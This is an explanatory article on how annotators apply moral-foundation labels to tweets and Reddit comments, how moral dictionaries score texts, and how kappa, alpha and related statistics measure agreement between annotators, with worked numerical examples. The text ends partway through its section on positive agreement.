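# Inter-annotator agreement on moral-foundation labels in text corpora

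## What is a moral-foundation label?

A moral-foundation label is a tag that a reader, called an annotator, attaches to a text to record which kind of moral concern it expresses, such as concern about harm or about loyalty to a group. The categories come from Moral Foundations Theory, a theory in social psychology that Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph set out in 2004. Researchers have since labelled large collections of tweets, Reddit comments and news articles, and have trained software to assign the same labels to new texts. Two annotators often choose different labels for the same text. Inter-annotator agreement is the extent to which their choices match.

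### The theory and its categories

Haidt and Joseph wanted to explain why moral codes around the world resemble one another and still differ so much. They compared morality to taste. Every cuisine has to appeal to the same five kinds of taste receptor, yet cuisines vary enormously, and moral codes may likewise build on a few innate sensitivities. In *Moral Foundations Theory*, Graham, Haidt and colleagues (2013) traced five such sensitivities, the foundations, to problems that human ancestors faced for a very long time. They linked care to protecting children, fairness to exchange with a partner who might cheat, loyalty to forming coalitions, authority to living in hierarchies, and purity (which they call sanctity) to the danger of infectious disease. Today a foundation can also be triggered by things very different from the original problem, as when baby seals arouse the care response or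 a vending machine that keeps the money arouses the fairness response.

The number five is open to dispute. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg held that morality comes down to justice, and others have argued the same for harm. Graham and colleagues were sure only that there is more than one foundation, and they expected their own list to change. Annotators use whatever list they have without taking a side. They see only words, whereas the foundations are hypothesized to be features of minds. A text is evidence of the values its author holds, or at least of those its author wishes to display.

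The largest collection of labelled tweets is the *Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus* (MFTC; Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues, 2020), which has about 35,000 tweets and a coding guide for annotators. In the guide, each foundation has two poles, a virtue that people ought to show and a vice that they ought to avoid. The guide includes a few anchor words for each pole to remind annotators of the concept.

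| Foundation | Virtue pole and some anchor words | Vice pole and some anchor words |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Care: protect, defend, compassion | Harm: kill, war, suffer |
| Fairness | Fairness: equal, justice, honesty | Cheating: unequal, unjust, dishonest |
| Loyalty | Loyalty: solidarity, nation, family | Betrayal: abandon, betray or rebel against the in-group |
| Authority | Authority: duty, law, order | Subversion: chaos, rebel against authority, betray one's role |
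| Purity | Purity: sacred, pure, serenity | Degradation: dirty, disgusting, revolting |

"Rebel" and "betray" each fall under two foundations, and only the target of the rebellion or betrayal shows which one applies. Each foundation's virtue and vice need separate labels because a text often expresses one without the other. "We must end suffering" and "We must provide kindness and compassion" both belong to the care foundation, but Hoover and colleagues doubt that the two sentences are psychologically equivalent.

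*Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) changed the list of foundations by dividing fairness into equality and proportionality. Equality is the intuition that people should have equal treatment and equal outcomes, and proportionality is the intuition that rewards should match merit or contribution. Critics had complained that the theory ignored systemic inequality, and earlier questionnaire studies had found that beliefs about equality and beliefs about merit are distinct. The two are not opposite ends of one scale, because a person can want pay to follow effort and also want less inequality in society, or can care little about either merit or equality.

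In *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (2022), Trager, Ziabari and colleagues labelled about 16,000 Reddit comments (the MFRC) with the revised list of six foundations, which Atari and colleagues had been testing since 2020. The MFTC still uses the older five. A researcher can convert new labels to old ones by merging equality and proportionality back into fairness, but converting an old fairness label to a new one requires rereading the tweet. The boundary between fairness and loyalty has also changed. The MFTC calls the fairness vice "cheating", and Graham and colleagues put marital fidelity under fairness, but Trager and colleagues list cheating among the vices of loyalty. A comment about an unfaithful husband could therefore move from fairness to loyalty even if readers understand it the same way.

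### Labelling one tweet

Here is an invented tweet: "Night nurses stayed with us all through the flood. Now the hospital cuts their pay and the director takes a bonus. Shame." An annotator following the MFTC coding guide labels it in four steps.

She first decides whether the tweet has moral content. If it has none, she enters the code NM, for nonmoral. The word "Shame" shows that this tweet does, though the contrast between the pay cut and the bonus would probably have been enough.

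Next the annotator picks the foundation that fits best. The tweet's author complains that the people who did the work lose money while someone else gains it, which points to fairness. The author is condemning a violation, which suggests the vice pole. The code is therefore FN, for fairness and negative.

Then she asks whether other foundations fit. The nurses "stayed with us", which suggests solidarity, the virtue pole of loyalty (LP). Another reader might see care in nurses' work during a flood, or betrayal in the hospital's treatment of staff who had been loyal to it. The guide allows several codes on one text but recommends some restraint, so that annotators do not inflate the frequency of any concern. Its example is prayer, which can be relevant to purity, and also to care when someone prays for another person's well-being. Suppose she adds only LP.

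Finally, she checks whether the tweet needs a note because it is in a foreign language, is fake, or appears many times. It doesn't, and she enters FN, LP for the tweet.

Another annotator could have entered FN, HP (HP is the code for care) without making an identifiable mistake. Hoover and colleagues trained their annotators to rely on explicit wording and guess as little as possible about the author's intent, which narrows the choice of labels but does not settle it.

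Annotators using the Reddit guide would label the same tweet differently. Annotators for the MFRC marked foundations without separating virtue from vice, so they would not record "negative". They would have to decide whether the complaint is that the nurses had earned better (proportionality), that the gap between director and staff is too wide (equality), or both. They also had a category for thin morality, meaning a moral judgement that appeals to no specific foundation, such as calling a man "a good guy". "Shame" alone might count as thin morality, but not in the full tweet, because the guide rules out that label wherever a foundation is present. Finally, annotators rate their confidence.

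### Other ways to set the task

Annotators for both corpora marked every category as present or absent in each text. This is the most common design, and Hoover and colleagues recommend it after trying an alternative. In some of their work, they also asked annotators to name the primary foundation. The annotators agreed well enough on whether a concern was present but far less on which concern was primary. Using only the primary label also loses information. The tweet about the nurses would be recorded only as fairness, and a program trained on it would treat it as an example of a text without loyalty.

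The Extended Moral Foundations Dictionary (eMFD), which Frederic Hopp and colleagues published in 2021, uses a different annotation task. A crowd worker receives a news article and one assigned foundation, then highlights the passages that express that foundation. If the nurses' story were an article and the assigned foundation were loyalty, the worker might highlight "stayed with us all through the flood" and not the pay cut. The missing highlight would not be evidence about fairness, because the worker was asked only about loyalty. Because workers know which foundation to look for, they may also find it where a reader free to choose any foundation would not. Two workers who both see loyalty in the article can still disagree about where the relevant passage starts and ends, which cannot happen when each text gets one yes or no per category.

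These differences affect what an agreement figure measures. A figure for dominant labels does not measure agreement on which foundations are present, even if the texts and annotators are the same.

### Classifiers, base rates and F1

Hand labelling is slow, so researchers use labelled texts to build classifiers, which are programs that predict whether a given label applies to a text. They fit each classifier to a set of texts and the annotators' answers for them, which are called the training labels. They then test it on labelled texts that they had held back, comparing its predictions with the annotators' answers.

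Most of the labels are rare, which complicates the comparison. The base rate of a label is the share of texts in a collection that carry it. In the MFRC, 323 of 16,123 comments (2%) carry the purity label and 2,032 (about 13%) carry the care label, even after the researchers deliberately favoured comments that were likely to be moral. Base rates also vary by topic. In the MFTC, the degradation label applies to 122 of 4,424 tweets about All Lives Matter (just under 3%) and 636 of 4,591 tweets about Hurricane Sandy (about 14%).

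Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 comments carry the purity label. A classifier flags 25 comments as purity, and 10 of those are right. Precision is the share of flagged texts that really carry the label: 10 out of 25, or 0.40. Recall is the share of texts with the label that the classifier found: 10 out of 20, or 0.50. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.40 \times 0.50}{0.40 + 0.50} \approx 0.44$$

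Accuracy would make the classifier look much better. The classifier made 25 errors (15 false alarms and 10 misses), so it was right on 97.5% of the comments. But a program that never flagged anything would be right on 98% of them while finding no purity. Its recall would be zero, and by the usual convention so would its F1. The harmonic mean also gives a low score to a program that flags everything. Flagging all 1,000 comments would give perfect recall and a precision of 0.02. The ordinary average of those is 0.51, but the F1 is about 0.04.

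F1 still depends on the base rate. When the same classifier, with the same rates of misses and false alarms, runs on a collection where 140 of 1,000 texts carry the label, it finds 70 of them and raises about 13 false alarms. Precision rises to 0.84 and recall stays at 0.50, so F1 rises to about 0.63 even though the classifier has not improved. A difference in F1 between care and purity, or between two corpora, may therefore partly reflect different base rates. Moreover, "right" means only that the prediction matches the annotators' label.

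### What people want the labels for

Social scientists want moral-foundation labels to study moral language in collections too large for any team to read. Hoover and colleagues describe, for example, one group that used labelled tweets from the Baltimore protests over the death of Freddie Gray to predict violent protest from moral rhetoric online. Another group used the Hurricane Sandy tweets to study whether moral framing is related to charitable donation.

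AI researchers use the labels to train and test systems. Trager and colleagues cite work that trained systems on the MFTC to write arguments with a chosen moral framing, and work that compared the answers of OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with human annotators' labels. They offer the MFRC as a benchmark for alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to human values.

That last use makes it easy to confuse recognising a value with holding it. The entry on morality in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science separates a normative sense of the word, what actually is good or bad, from a descriptive one, what people consider good or bad. Foundation labels are descriptive. Graham and colleagues state at the outset that their project is "descriptive, not normative". Purity shows why the distinction matters, since they list immigration among the things that now trigger the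 disgust behind that foundation. An annotator who labels a tweet calling migrants dirty as degradation has recognised the kind of moral appeal it makes, and may well find the tweet vile. Similarly, a language model that matched the annotators on every comment could tell which concerns readers find in a text, but might still act on none of them, or on the wrong ones.

A label can also leave unclear whether a text's author approves of what the label names. Hoover and colleagues define the vice poles as concerns about what people must not do, which implies that a tweet labeled as subversion objects to subversion. But the only worked example in their coding guide gives the subversion code, AN, to a text whose author wants anarchy and calls it the only way to be. The label evidently covers both people who welcome disorder and people who deplore it, so a researcher who counted these labels to measure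 respect for authority would be combining the two groups.

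## How do moral dictionaries score a text?

A moral dictionary is a list of words that researchers have assigned to moral foundations. A program looks up every word of a text in the list and turns the matches into a score for each foundation, so a researcher can score a million articles without reading them. The simplest programs treat a text as a "bag of words", meaning they ignore word order, so "The nurse robbed the thief" and "The thief robbed the nurse" get the same score. The dictionaries differ mainly in how their makers chose the words and how much each word counts.

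### Lists chosen by experts

Jesse Graham, Jonathan Haidt and Brian Nosek published the first Moral Foundations Dictionary (MFD) in 2009 and used it to compare sermons from Unitarian and Baptist churches. According to Hopp, Fisher and colleagues in *The extended Moral Foundations Dictionary (eMFD)* (2021), the three drew words from thesauruses and conversations with colleagues, picking those that seemed to them the best examples of upholding or violating a foundation.

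The list is short, with 158 whole words and 166 stems by the count in *MoralStrength* (Araque, Gatti and Kalimeri, 2019). A stem matches every word that begins with it, so "abuse*" covers "abused" and "abusers". Most entries belong to just one of eleven categories: a virtue and a vice category for each of the five foundations, and one for general moral words. For example, "safe" is in the virtue category for care and "kill" is in the vice category.

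Graham and Haidt made the dictionary for a general word-counting program, Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC). Their download page, *other materials*, describes the result as the proportions of virtue and vice words for each foundation. For a category $c$, the score is

$$\text{score}_c = 100 \times \frac{\text{words in the text that match category } c}{\text{all words in the text}}$$

A 200-word sermon with four harm words scores 2% for harm. Every match counts the same, so "hurt" adds as much as "kill".

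The categories differ in size. Araque and colleagues count 16 entries in the original MFD for the virtue of care and 55 for degradation, the vice of purity. A text therefore has more chances to match a degradation word than a care word, so a higher score for degradation does not necessarily mean that the writer cares more about it. *Development and Validation of the Japanese Moral Foundations Dictionary* (2018) corrected for this by also dividing each count by the number of dictionary words for the foundation.

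Stems can also match unrelated words. When Araque and colleagues looked up the MFD's stems in a larger database of English words, "caste" matched "caster sugar" and "church" matched "Churchill". They deleted both matches by hand, but a program that simply matches the beginnings of words would count them.

Jeremy Frimer, Haidt, Graham and others released a second version, MFD 2.0, in 2017. As before, they started with hand-picked words, but they then searched for others with similar meanings. *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) gives its size as 2,014 words, about six times as many entries as the original. It has ten categories, a virtue and a vice for each foundation. The documentation of *data_dictionary_MFD*, a copy of the list for the statistical language R, notes that the dictionary's makers recommend MFD 2.0 over the first version.

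Each match still adds one to its category, but the longer list contains more everyday words. The samples in *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (2023) include "nurse" and "mother" under care, "father" and "police" under authority, and "organic" and "pandemic" under purity. A sentence about a nurse catching a bus would score on care. The survey describes each word as belonging to a single category, but there seem to be exceptions. "Allegiance" is an authority word in the Mformer sample and a loyalty word in the sample in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025).

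### Rating the words

Araque and colleagues built the MoralStrength dictionary to record how strongly each word expresses a moral concern. They began by expanding the original Moral Foundations Dictionary (MFD) with WordNet, a lexical database. For each entry they collected the words that shared its stem, so "traitor" also brought in "traitorous" and "traitorously". After deleting the false matches they had 1,148 words, 996 of them in the ten virtue and vice categories.

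Crowd workers then rated each word on a nine-point scale that ran from one pole of a foundation to the other, such as from harm to care, with neutral in the middle. At least five people rated each word. They also rated how pleasant the word was, which let Araque and colleagues catch careless work. Each batch of 20 words included four whose pleasantness an earlier study had measured, and the researchers threw out the answers of anyone who got more than one of the four wrong. They could not check the moral ratings this way because nobody had published fine-grained moral ratings to compare them with.

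The ratings can be turned into scores in several ways. The simplest is to count the words rated above and below the midpoint for each foundation, which gives ten numbers for five foundations. Another is to take the average, standard deviation, median and maximum of the ratings for each foundation. Suppose a text contains two words from the care list, rated 8 and 2. Their average is 5, the same as for two neutral words, but their standard deviation is 3 instead of 0, which shows that the text mentions both care and harm.

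Araque and colleagues used these numbers as inputs to a classifier trained on labelled tweets, not as final results. Using MoralStrength this way therefore requires annotators' labels, whereas a researcher can apply the MFD without labelling anything.

### Measuring similarity instead of counting

If a text contains no words from the list, as often happens with tweets, counting gives zero for every foundation. Distributed dictionary representation (DDR), which Garten and colleagues introduced in 2018, scores such texts by using word embeddings. An embedding represents a word as a vector, a list of numbers learned from a large collection of text. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors, so the vector for "sympathy" will be close to the one for "compassion", even if only "compassion" is on the list.

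Duan, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *Constructing Vec-tionaries to Extract Latent Message Features from Texts*, illustrate the method with four seed words for care: "kindness", "compassion", "nurture" and "empathy". The program averages their vectors to get a vector $\mathbf{c}$ for the concept of care. It averages the vectors of the words in the text to get a vector $\mathbf{d}$ for the text. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two:

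$$\cos(\mathbf{c},\mathbf{d}) = \frac{\mathbf{c}\cdot\mathbf{d}}{\lVert\mathbf{c}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{d}\rVert}$$

The numerator multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds the products. The denominator is the product of their lengths, so only direction matters. Embeddings often have 300 dimensions, but two are enough to show the calculation. If $\mathbf{c} = (3, 1)$ and $\mathbf{d} = (1, 2)$, the numerator is $3 \times 1 + 1 \times 2 = 5$, the lengths are $\sqrt{10}$ and $\sqrt{5}$, and the cosine is about 0.71. A text vector of $(2, 4)$ would give the same result.

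A cosine of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. The score is not a share of words or a probability. Almost any text gets some score for care, even a weather report, so researchers have to choose a cut-off to separate texts that express care from texts that don't.

The result also depends on the seed words. Duan and colleagues point out that Garten's team used four seed words for care, while another team used a slightly longer list with few words in common. DDR can also place a text close to both harm and care, because the average vector for harm words usually does not point away from the average for care words. A later method, SEMAXIS, addresses this by subtracting the vice average from the virtue average and using the difference as a single axis from harm to care.

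### Letting readers weight the words

Experts chose the words for the original MFD, and researchers chose the seed words for DDR. Hopp and colleagues wanted the eMFD's weights to reflect how ordinary readers respond to words in context, so they computed the weights from crowd workers' highlights. They kept the workers' training brief because earlier annotation experiments had favoured quick, intuitive responses.

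The researchers recruited 854 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research tasks, aiming to match the population on gender and political affiliation. The recruits leaned slightly to the left, but the researchers found no significant effect on the annotations. Each person learned the basics of the theory and the highlighting tool online, then received 15 randomly selected articles plus five that everyone saw, with one randomly assigned foundation for each article. The 557 people who finished produced 63,958 highlights.

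The articles came from ten outlets, including Breitbart, Reuters and *The New York Times*, and dated from November 2016 to January 2017. Hopp and colleagues selected 2,995 of them. The annotators covered 1,010, and the researchers kept the other 1,985 to test the finished dictionary. To get more moral content, the researchers had excluded any article without a word from the original MFD. So although the annotators chose the new dictionary's words, the experts' old list had some influence on which articles they read.

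Hopp and colleagues then dropped highlights from the five shared articles, so that those articles would not dominate the dictionary. They also dropped highlights shorter than three words and all work by people who had spent less than 45 minutes on the platform. They kept an article only if at least two annotators had read it for different foundations. This left 36,011 highlights by 510 people in 991 articles. The researchers then split the highlights into words and removed names, numbers and stop words (words such as "the" that carry little meaning by themselves).

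The weight of a word $w$ for a foundation $f$ is the fraction of its appearances that readers highlighted:

$$p_{w,f} = \frac{\text{times annotators assigned } f \text{ highlighted } w}{\text{times annotators assigned } f \text{ saw } w}$$

In a hypothetical example from Hopp and colleagues, annotators looking for care see "kill" 500 times and highlight it 400 times, which gives the word a care weight of 0.8. Its care weight in the released dictionary is 0.40, according to *A Moral- and Event- Centric Inspection of Gender Bias in Fairy Tales* (2022), which applies the eMFD to sentences about fairy-tale characters.

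For each foundation, the denominator counts only readings by annotators who were looking for that foundation, so a word's five weights need not add up to 1. If people often highlight the same word for care and for authority, it can have high weights for both. When the language model Claude Opus 4.6 sorted the eMFD's words into themes for *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026), it placed "respect" and "honor" among the care words, whereas MFD 2.0 lists both under authority.

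Every word in a highlighted passage gains weight, even if it wasn't the reason for the highlight. If a reader looking for authority highlights "protesters throwing bottles at police", "throwing" gains as much weight as "police". The Mformer study's sample of the highest-scoring authority words includes "throwing", and its sample for purity includes "tissue" and "swamp". "Swamp" is probably there because Donald Trump's promise to "drain the swamp" was in the news at the time.

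Hopp and colleagues removed the rarest words. They kept a word only if it appeared in at least five highlights for at least one foundation and annotators had seen it at least ten times under each foundation. This left 3,270 of the 15,953 words. For a word seen only ten times under a foundation, one more highlight would change its weight for that foundation by 0.1, so the weights of the less common words are rough.

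The eMFD gives each word a sentiment score for each foundation instead of sorting words into virtue and vice categories. Hopp and colleagues used VADER, a rule-based program, to rate the tone of every highlight from −1 (most negative) to +1 (most positive), then averaged the results for each word. The care sentiment of "kill" is −0.69. Tone is only a rough guide to whether a passage upholds or violates a foundation. A passage about rescuers who stop a massacre upholds care, but it might contain enough grim words to get a negative score.

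Each word therefore has ten numbers, five weights and five sentiment scores. To score a text, Hopp and colleagues' program, eMFDscore, removes the stop words, looks up the rest, and averages each of the ten numbers over the words that it finds. If $m$ words of the text are in the dictionary, counting repeats, the score for foundation $f$ is

$$\text{score}_f = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} p_{w_i,f}$$

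The program can also use grammar. In "The United States condemned North Korea", it can identify the United States as the one condemning and North Korea as the target, then average the scores of the moral words linked to each. Hopp and colleagues also made a shorter list of 689 words for psychology experiments that show people single words. This list assigns each word only to its highest-weighted foundation and classifies it as virtue or vice by the word's own tone.

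### Scoring one sentence two ways

"Do not kill" is a good test sentence because only one of its words is in either dictionary. The original MFD lists "kill" as a harm word. Since it is one of three words, the sentence scores 33.3% for harm and zero for every other category. With the eMFD, the program first removes "do" and "not" as stop words, so the sentence gets the scores for "kill" alone, which are 0.40 for care and −0.69 for sentiment.

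| Sentence | Original MFD, harm | eMFD, care weight | eMFD, care sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not kill | 33.3% | 0.40 | −0.69 |
| Kill them all | 33.3% | 0.40 | −0.69 |
| He was there, but he did not kill | 12.5% | 0.40 | −0.69 |

Neither method distinguishes the commandment from the order to kill, because "not" has no effect on the result. The methods differ on the third sentence, which has eight words, so its MFD score drops to one eighth while its eMFD score stays at 0.40. This is because the MFD score measures the proportion of harm words in the text, whereas the eMFD score averages how strongly the listed words are associated with care, regardless of how many there are.

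The average can also fall when a text gets longer. If a sentence's only listed word were "kill", with a care weight of 0.40, adding a listed word with a weight of 0.10 would lower its care score to 0.25, even though the sentence still mentions killing. In the original MFD, the added word would affect the score only by making the sentence longer.

The eMFD also gives scores for the other four foundations, because "kill" has a weight for each of them. The original MFD counts the word only towards harm. The eMFD also has different scores for "bring" and "brought", so the fairy-tale study left verbs in their original tense.

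These differences carry over to real articles. In the 1,985 articles that Hopp and colleagues had set aside, eMFD care scores correlated at 0.62 with MFD 2.0 counts of harm words, but loyalty scores correlated at only 0.16 with counts of betrayal words. Scores from the older dictionaries clustered near zero with a long tail of high values, as counts of uncommon words tend to do, while most eMFD scores followed a bell curve. A researcher who switches dictionaries may get a different ranking of the same articles, and these comparisons don't show which ranking is closer to what readers find.

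### Running the eMFD on the world's news

Dictionaries can quickly score more text than any team of annotators could. The GDELT Project, which monitors news worldwide, reports in *A 3.5 Year 634-Million Article Historical Backfile* that it applied the eMFD to more than 634 million articles in 65 languages, going back to January 2017. Each year of coverage took 10 to 20 minutes to score. GDELT had already been scoring news with the original MFD, and Hopp and colleagues used those scores when they chose articles for their annotators.

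The published code divides the total weight by the number of matched words, so an article with one moral word can score as high as an article full of them. GDELT also reports the number of matched words, as it explains in *Extended Moral Foundation Dictionary (eMFD) Added To GCAM!*. A user can divide this number by the article's word count to find the share of the text that the score is based on.

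The eMFD lists only English words. GDELT machine-translated articles in other languages into English before scoring them, and warned that the dictionary was not designed or calibrated for translated text. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) instead translated the dictionary to score language models' moral reasoning in five other languages. As a check, it translated the words back into English, and their average cosine similarity to the originals ranged from 0.81 for Hindi to 0.68 for Arabic. Some words have no exact equivalent. In the Japanese version of the original MFD, the word *kizu* stands for "hurt", "wound" and "stain", so it counts towards both harm and degradation.

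### Two newer tools

Duan and colleagues combined the eMFD with word embeddings in what they call a "vec-tionary". They first give each eMFD word a signed value $s_i$ for a foundation, which is its weight with a plus or minus sign taken from its sentiment. For "kill" on care, that is −0.40. Then a program searches for the direction $\mathbf{m}$ in the embedding space that best reproduces those values:

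$$\min_{\lVert\mathbf{m}\rVert=1} \sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\cos(\mathbf{w}_i,\mathbf{m}) - s_i\right)^2$$

Here $\mathbf{w}_i$ is the vector of word $i$, and $N$ is the number of words. The formula combines all 3,270 words into an axis from harm to care, giving stronger words more weight. Any word with a vector has a position on this axis, even if no annotator highlighted it.

Duan and colleagues compute three scores from the cosines between a text's words and the axis. Strength is the average of their absolute values, valence is their plain average, and ambivalence is their variance. They give the example of a tweet about saving human life by culling sick chickens. If "saving" had a cosine of 0.3 and "culling" −0.3 (invented values), those two words would give a valence of zero, a strength of 0.3 and an ambivalence of 0.09. Valence alone would make the tweet look neutral, though it contains both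 care and harm.

The other new tool, presented in *The Extended Morality as Cooperation Dictionary (eMACD)* (2025) by Malik, Youk and colleagues, uses the categories of a rival theory, morality as cooperation. This theory holds that moral rules are ways of solving problems of cooperation, and it sorts them into seven kinds: family values, group loyalty, reciprocity, heroism, deference, fairness and property rights. Crowd workers annotated texts for the eMACD on the same online platform that Hopp and colleagues had used. Malik and colleagues report that the eMACD did better than earlier dictionaries, including the eMFD, in most of ten comparisons on material such as news, presidential speeches and films.

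Some of the seven categories resemble moral foundations: group loyalty is close to the loyalty foundation, and deference is close to the authority foundation. But Moral Foundations Theory has no foundation for property, and the seven categories do not include purity, so a researcher who found a rise in purity language with the eMFD could not replicate the finding with the eMACD.

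## How is agreement between annotators measured?

Suppose Ana and Ben read the same 1,000 tweets and mark the ones that express purity. Each marks 50 tweets, but only 10 are marked by both. Their agreement is 0.92, 0.84, 0.20 or 0.16, depending on the statistic. The statistics differ mainly in how they treat the tweets that neither person marked and how they define chance agreement.

| | Ben: purity | Ben: not purity | Total |
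|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: purity | 10 (*a*) | 40 (*b*) | 50 |
| Ana: not purity | 40 (*c*) | 910 (*d*) | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

### Raw agreement

Raw agreement, also called observed or percentage agreement, is the share of tweets on which the two gave the same answer:

$$P_o = \frac{a+d}{N} = \frac{10+910}{1000} = 0.92$$

Of the 920 matches, 910 are tweets that Ana and Ben both left unmarked. If they had each marked the same number of tweets as purity but had none in common, they would still have matched on 900. Artstein describes a real task with the same problem, finding the places in a scientific text where a gene gets a new name. Only about 200 of some 19,000 words and symbols qualified, so two annotators who picked entirely different sets of 200 would agree on 98% of the text.

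Raw agreement also depends on the number of categories. Two people choosing at random agree half the time when there are two categories and a third of the time when there are three (Artstein and Poesio, 2008, *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*). Raw agreement on "moral or nonmoral" is therefore not comparable with raw agreement on a choice among ten virtues and vices.

### Cohen's kappa

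In 1960 Jacob Cohen proposed a statistic that subtracts the agreement expected by chance, $P_e$, and divides by the most that anyone could achieve beyond chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Chance here has a specific meaning. Cohen's formula supposes that each annotator keeps her own rate of marking but assigns the marks without regard to the tweets, and independently of the other annotator. Ana and Ben each mark 5%. They would both say yes on $0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.0025$ of the tweets and both say no on $0.95 \times 0.95 = 0.9025$, so $P_e = 0.905$ and

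$$\kappa = \frac{0.92 - 0.905}{1 - 0.905} = \frac{0.015}{0.095} \approx 0.16$$

The annotators would agree 90.5% of the time by chance, and their actual agreement is about a sixth of the way from there to 100%, so their kappa is about one sixth. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

With a common label, Ana and Ben might each mark 500 tweets, including 460 that they both mark. They still disagree on 80 tweets, so raw agreement is still 0.92, but chance agreement is only 0.50 and kappa is 0.84.

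Kappa also depends on how much the annotators' rates differ. If Ana marks 80 tweets and Ben 20, with 10 in common as before, they again disagree on 80 tweets, but $P_e$ falls slightly, to 0.903. Kappa therefore rises to 0.17, even though they now disagree about how often the label applies. The effect is larger in Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, where two raters with a raw agreement of 0.60 get a kappa of 0.13 when they say yes to 70% and 60% of the cases, and 0.26 when they say yes to 30% and 60%.

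### Fleiss's kappa

Most corpora have three or more annotators per text. Joseph Fleiss's version of kappa, from 1971, handles them by counting pairs. If $n$ people label tweet $i$, and $n_{i1}$ of them say yes while $n_{i0}$ say no, the share of pairs who agree is

$$P_i = \frac{n_{i1}(n_{i1}-1) + n_{i0}(n_{i0}-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

When two out of three annotators say yes, $P_i = (2 + 0)/6 = 1/3$, because only one of the three possible pairs agrees. The average of $P_i$ over all tweets replaces $P_o$. For chance agreement, Fleiss pooled everyone's labels into a single rate $p$, so that $P_e = p^2 + (1-p)^2$. If Carla joins Ana and Ben and also marks 50 tweets, including 10 that Ana marked and 10 that Ben marked, the average pair still agrees on 92% of tweets and the pooled rate is still 5%. Fleiss's kappa is therefore also 0.16.

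Fleiss's kappa calculates chance agreement as if all annotators marked tweets at the same pooled rate. If Ana marks 80 tweets and Ben marks 20, the pooled rate is still 5% and the result is still 0.16, so the difference between them doesn't raise the score. Artstein and Poesio note that the name is a historical accident. The statistic generalises William Scott's pi (1955), an older coefficient that also pools rates, rather than Cohen's kappa.

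Both formulas can handle many categories, but they allow only one per item. Annotators for the Twitter and Reddit corpora could give a text several labels, and the simplest solution is to calculate a separate yes-or-no kappa for each label. *Measuring agreement among several raters* (2025) offers a single figure, which divides the sum of $P_o - P_e$ over all the labels by the sum of $1 - P_e$. For the rare and common labels in the example, this gives $(0.015 + 0.42)/(0.095 + 0.50) \approx 0.73$. The common label dominates the result, so readers can't tell from 0.73 that the annotators barely agree on purity. The paper recommends checking each category's contribution.

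### Krippendorff's alpha and missing labels

Fleiss's formula requires the same number of labels on every text. The MFTC doesn't meet that condition, since Hoover and colleagues had between three and eight people label each #MeToo tweet. A statistic by Klaus Krippendorff, a researcher in content analysis, tolerates such gaps. It compares disagreements instead of agreements:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

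$D_o$ is the share of pairs of labels on the same tweet that differ, which is 0.08 for Ana and Ben. $D_e$ is the share that would differ if one drew the pairs from the whole pile of labels, ignoring which tweet each belongs to. The pile has 100 yeses and 1,900 noes, so

$$D_e = \frac{2 \times 100 \times 1900}{2000 \times 1999} \approx 0.095, \qquad \alpha \approx 1 - \frac{0.08}{0.095} \approx 0.16$$

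With two annotators and no missing labels, alpha and Cohen's kappa can differ slightly, although *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, equates them. Alpha pools the annotators' labels, as Fleiss's kappa does, so when Ana marks 80 tweets and Ben marks 20, alpha stays at 0.16 while Cohen's kappa goes to 0.17. The difference seldom matters for yes-or-no labels. The guide also describes versions of alpha for ordered or numerical ratings, which treat close ratings as smaller disagreements than distant ones.

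Alpha is calculated from pairs of labels on the same tweet, so a tweet that only one person labelled is left out. All pairs from the other tweets are included. This works well if labels are missing by accident, for instance because an annotator ran out of time. But if annotators skip the tweets they find hard, the remaining labels come from easier tweets, and alpha will be too high.

A missing label is also different from a "no". Recording "no" for the four foundations that an eMFD annotator was not asked about would create thousands of agreements based on judgments that no annotator made.

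### PABAK

Ted Byrt and two colleagues proposed the prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa in 1993, for medical research. It keeps Cohen's formula but fixes chance agreement at one half, as if both annotators tossed a coin for each tweet:

$$\text{PABAK} = \frac{P_o - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} = 2P_o - 1 = 0.84$$

PABAK is therefore raw agreement on a different scale. It adds no information about the labels and treats missing labels the same way raw agreement does.

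Its name refers to two quantities that Byrt's team recommended reporting with kappa. The prevalence index, $PI = (a-d)/N$, is zero when shared yeses and shared noes are equally common. The bias index, $BI = (b-c)/N$, is zero when both annotators use the label equally often. Putting them into Cohen's formula gives

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{PABAK} - PI^2 + BI^2}{1 - PI^2 + BI^2}$$

For Ana and Ben, $PI$ is $-0.90$ and $BI$ is 0, so kappa is $(0.84 - 0.81)/(1 - 0.81) \approx 0.16$. PABAK is what kappa would be if both indices were zero.

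With two categories, PABAK is identical to an older coefficient, S, which Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein published in 1954. S treats all categories as equally likely. Artstein and Poesio criticise it because a researcher can raise it by adding categories that nobody uses. If Ana and Ben had a third option, "can't tell", and never chose it, S would rise from 0.84 to 0.88. Artstein and Poesio also reject the argument that equal likelihood is the natural assumption when nobody knows the true rates in advance, because the rates can be estimated afterwards from the labels.

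### Agreement on positive cases

Domenic Cicchetti and Alvan Feinstein suggested in 1990 that researchers report agreement on yes and agreement on no separately. Positive agreement is

$$P_{pos} = \frac{2a}{2a+b+c} = \frac{20}{100} = 0.20$$

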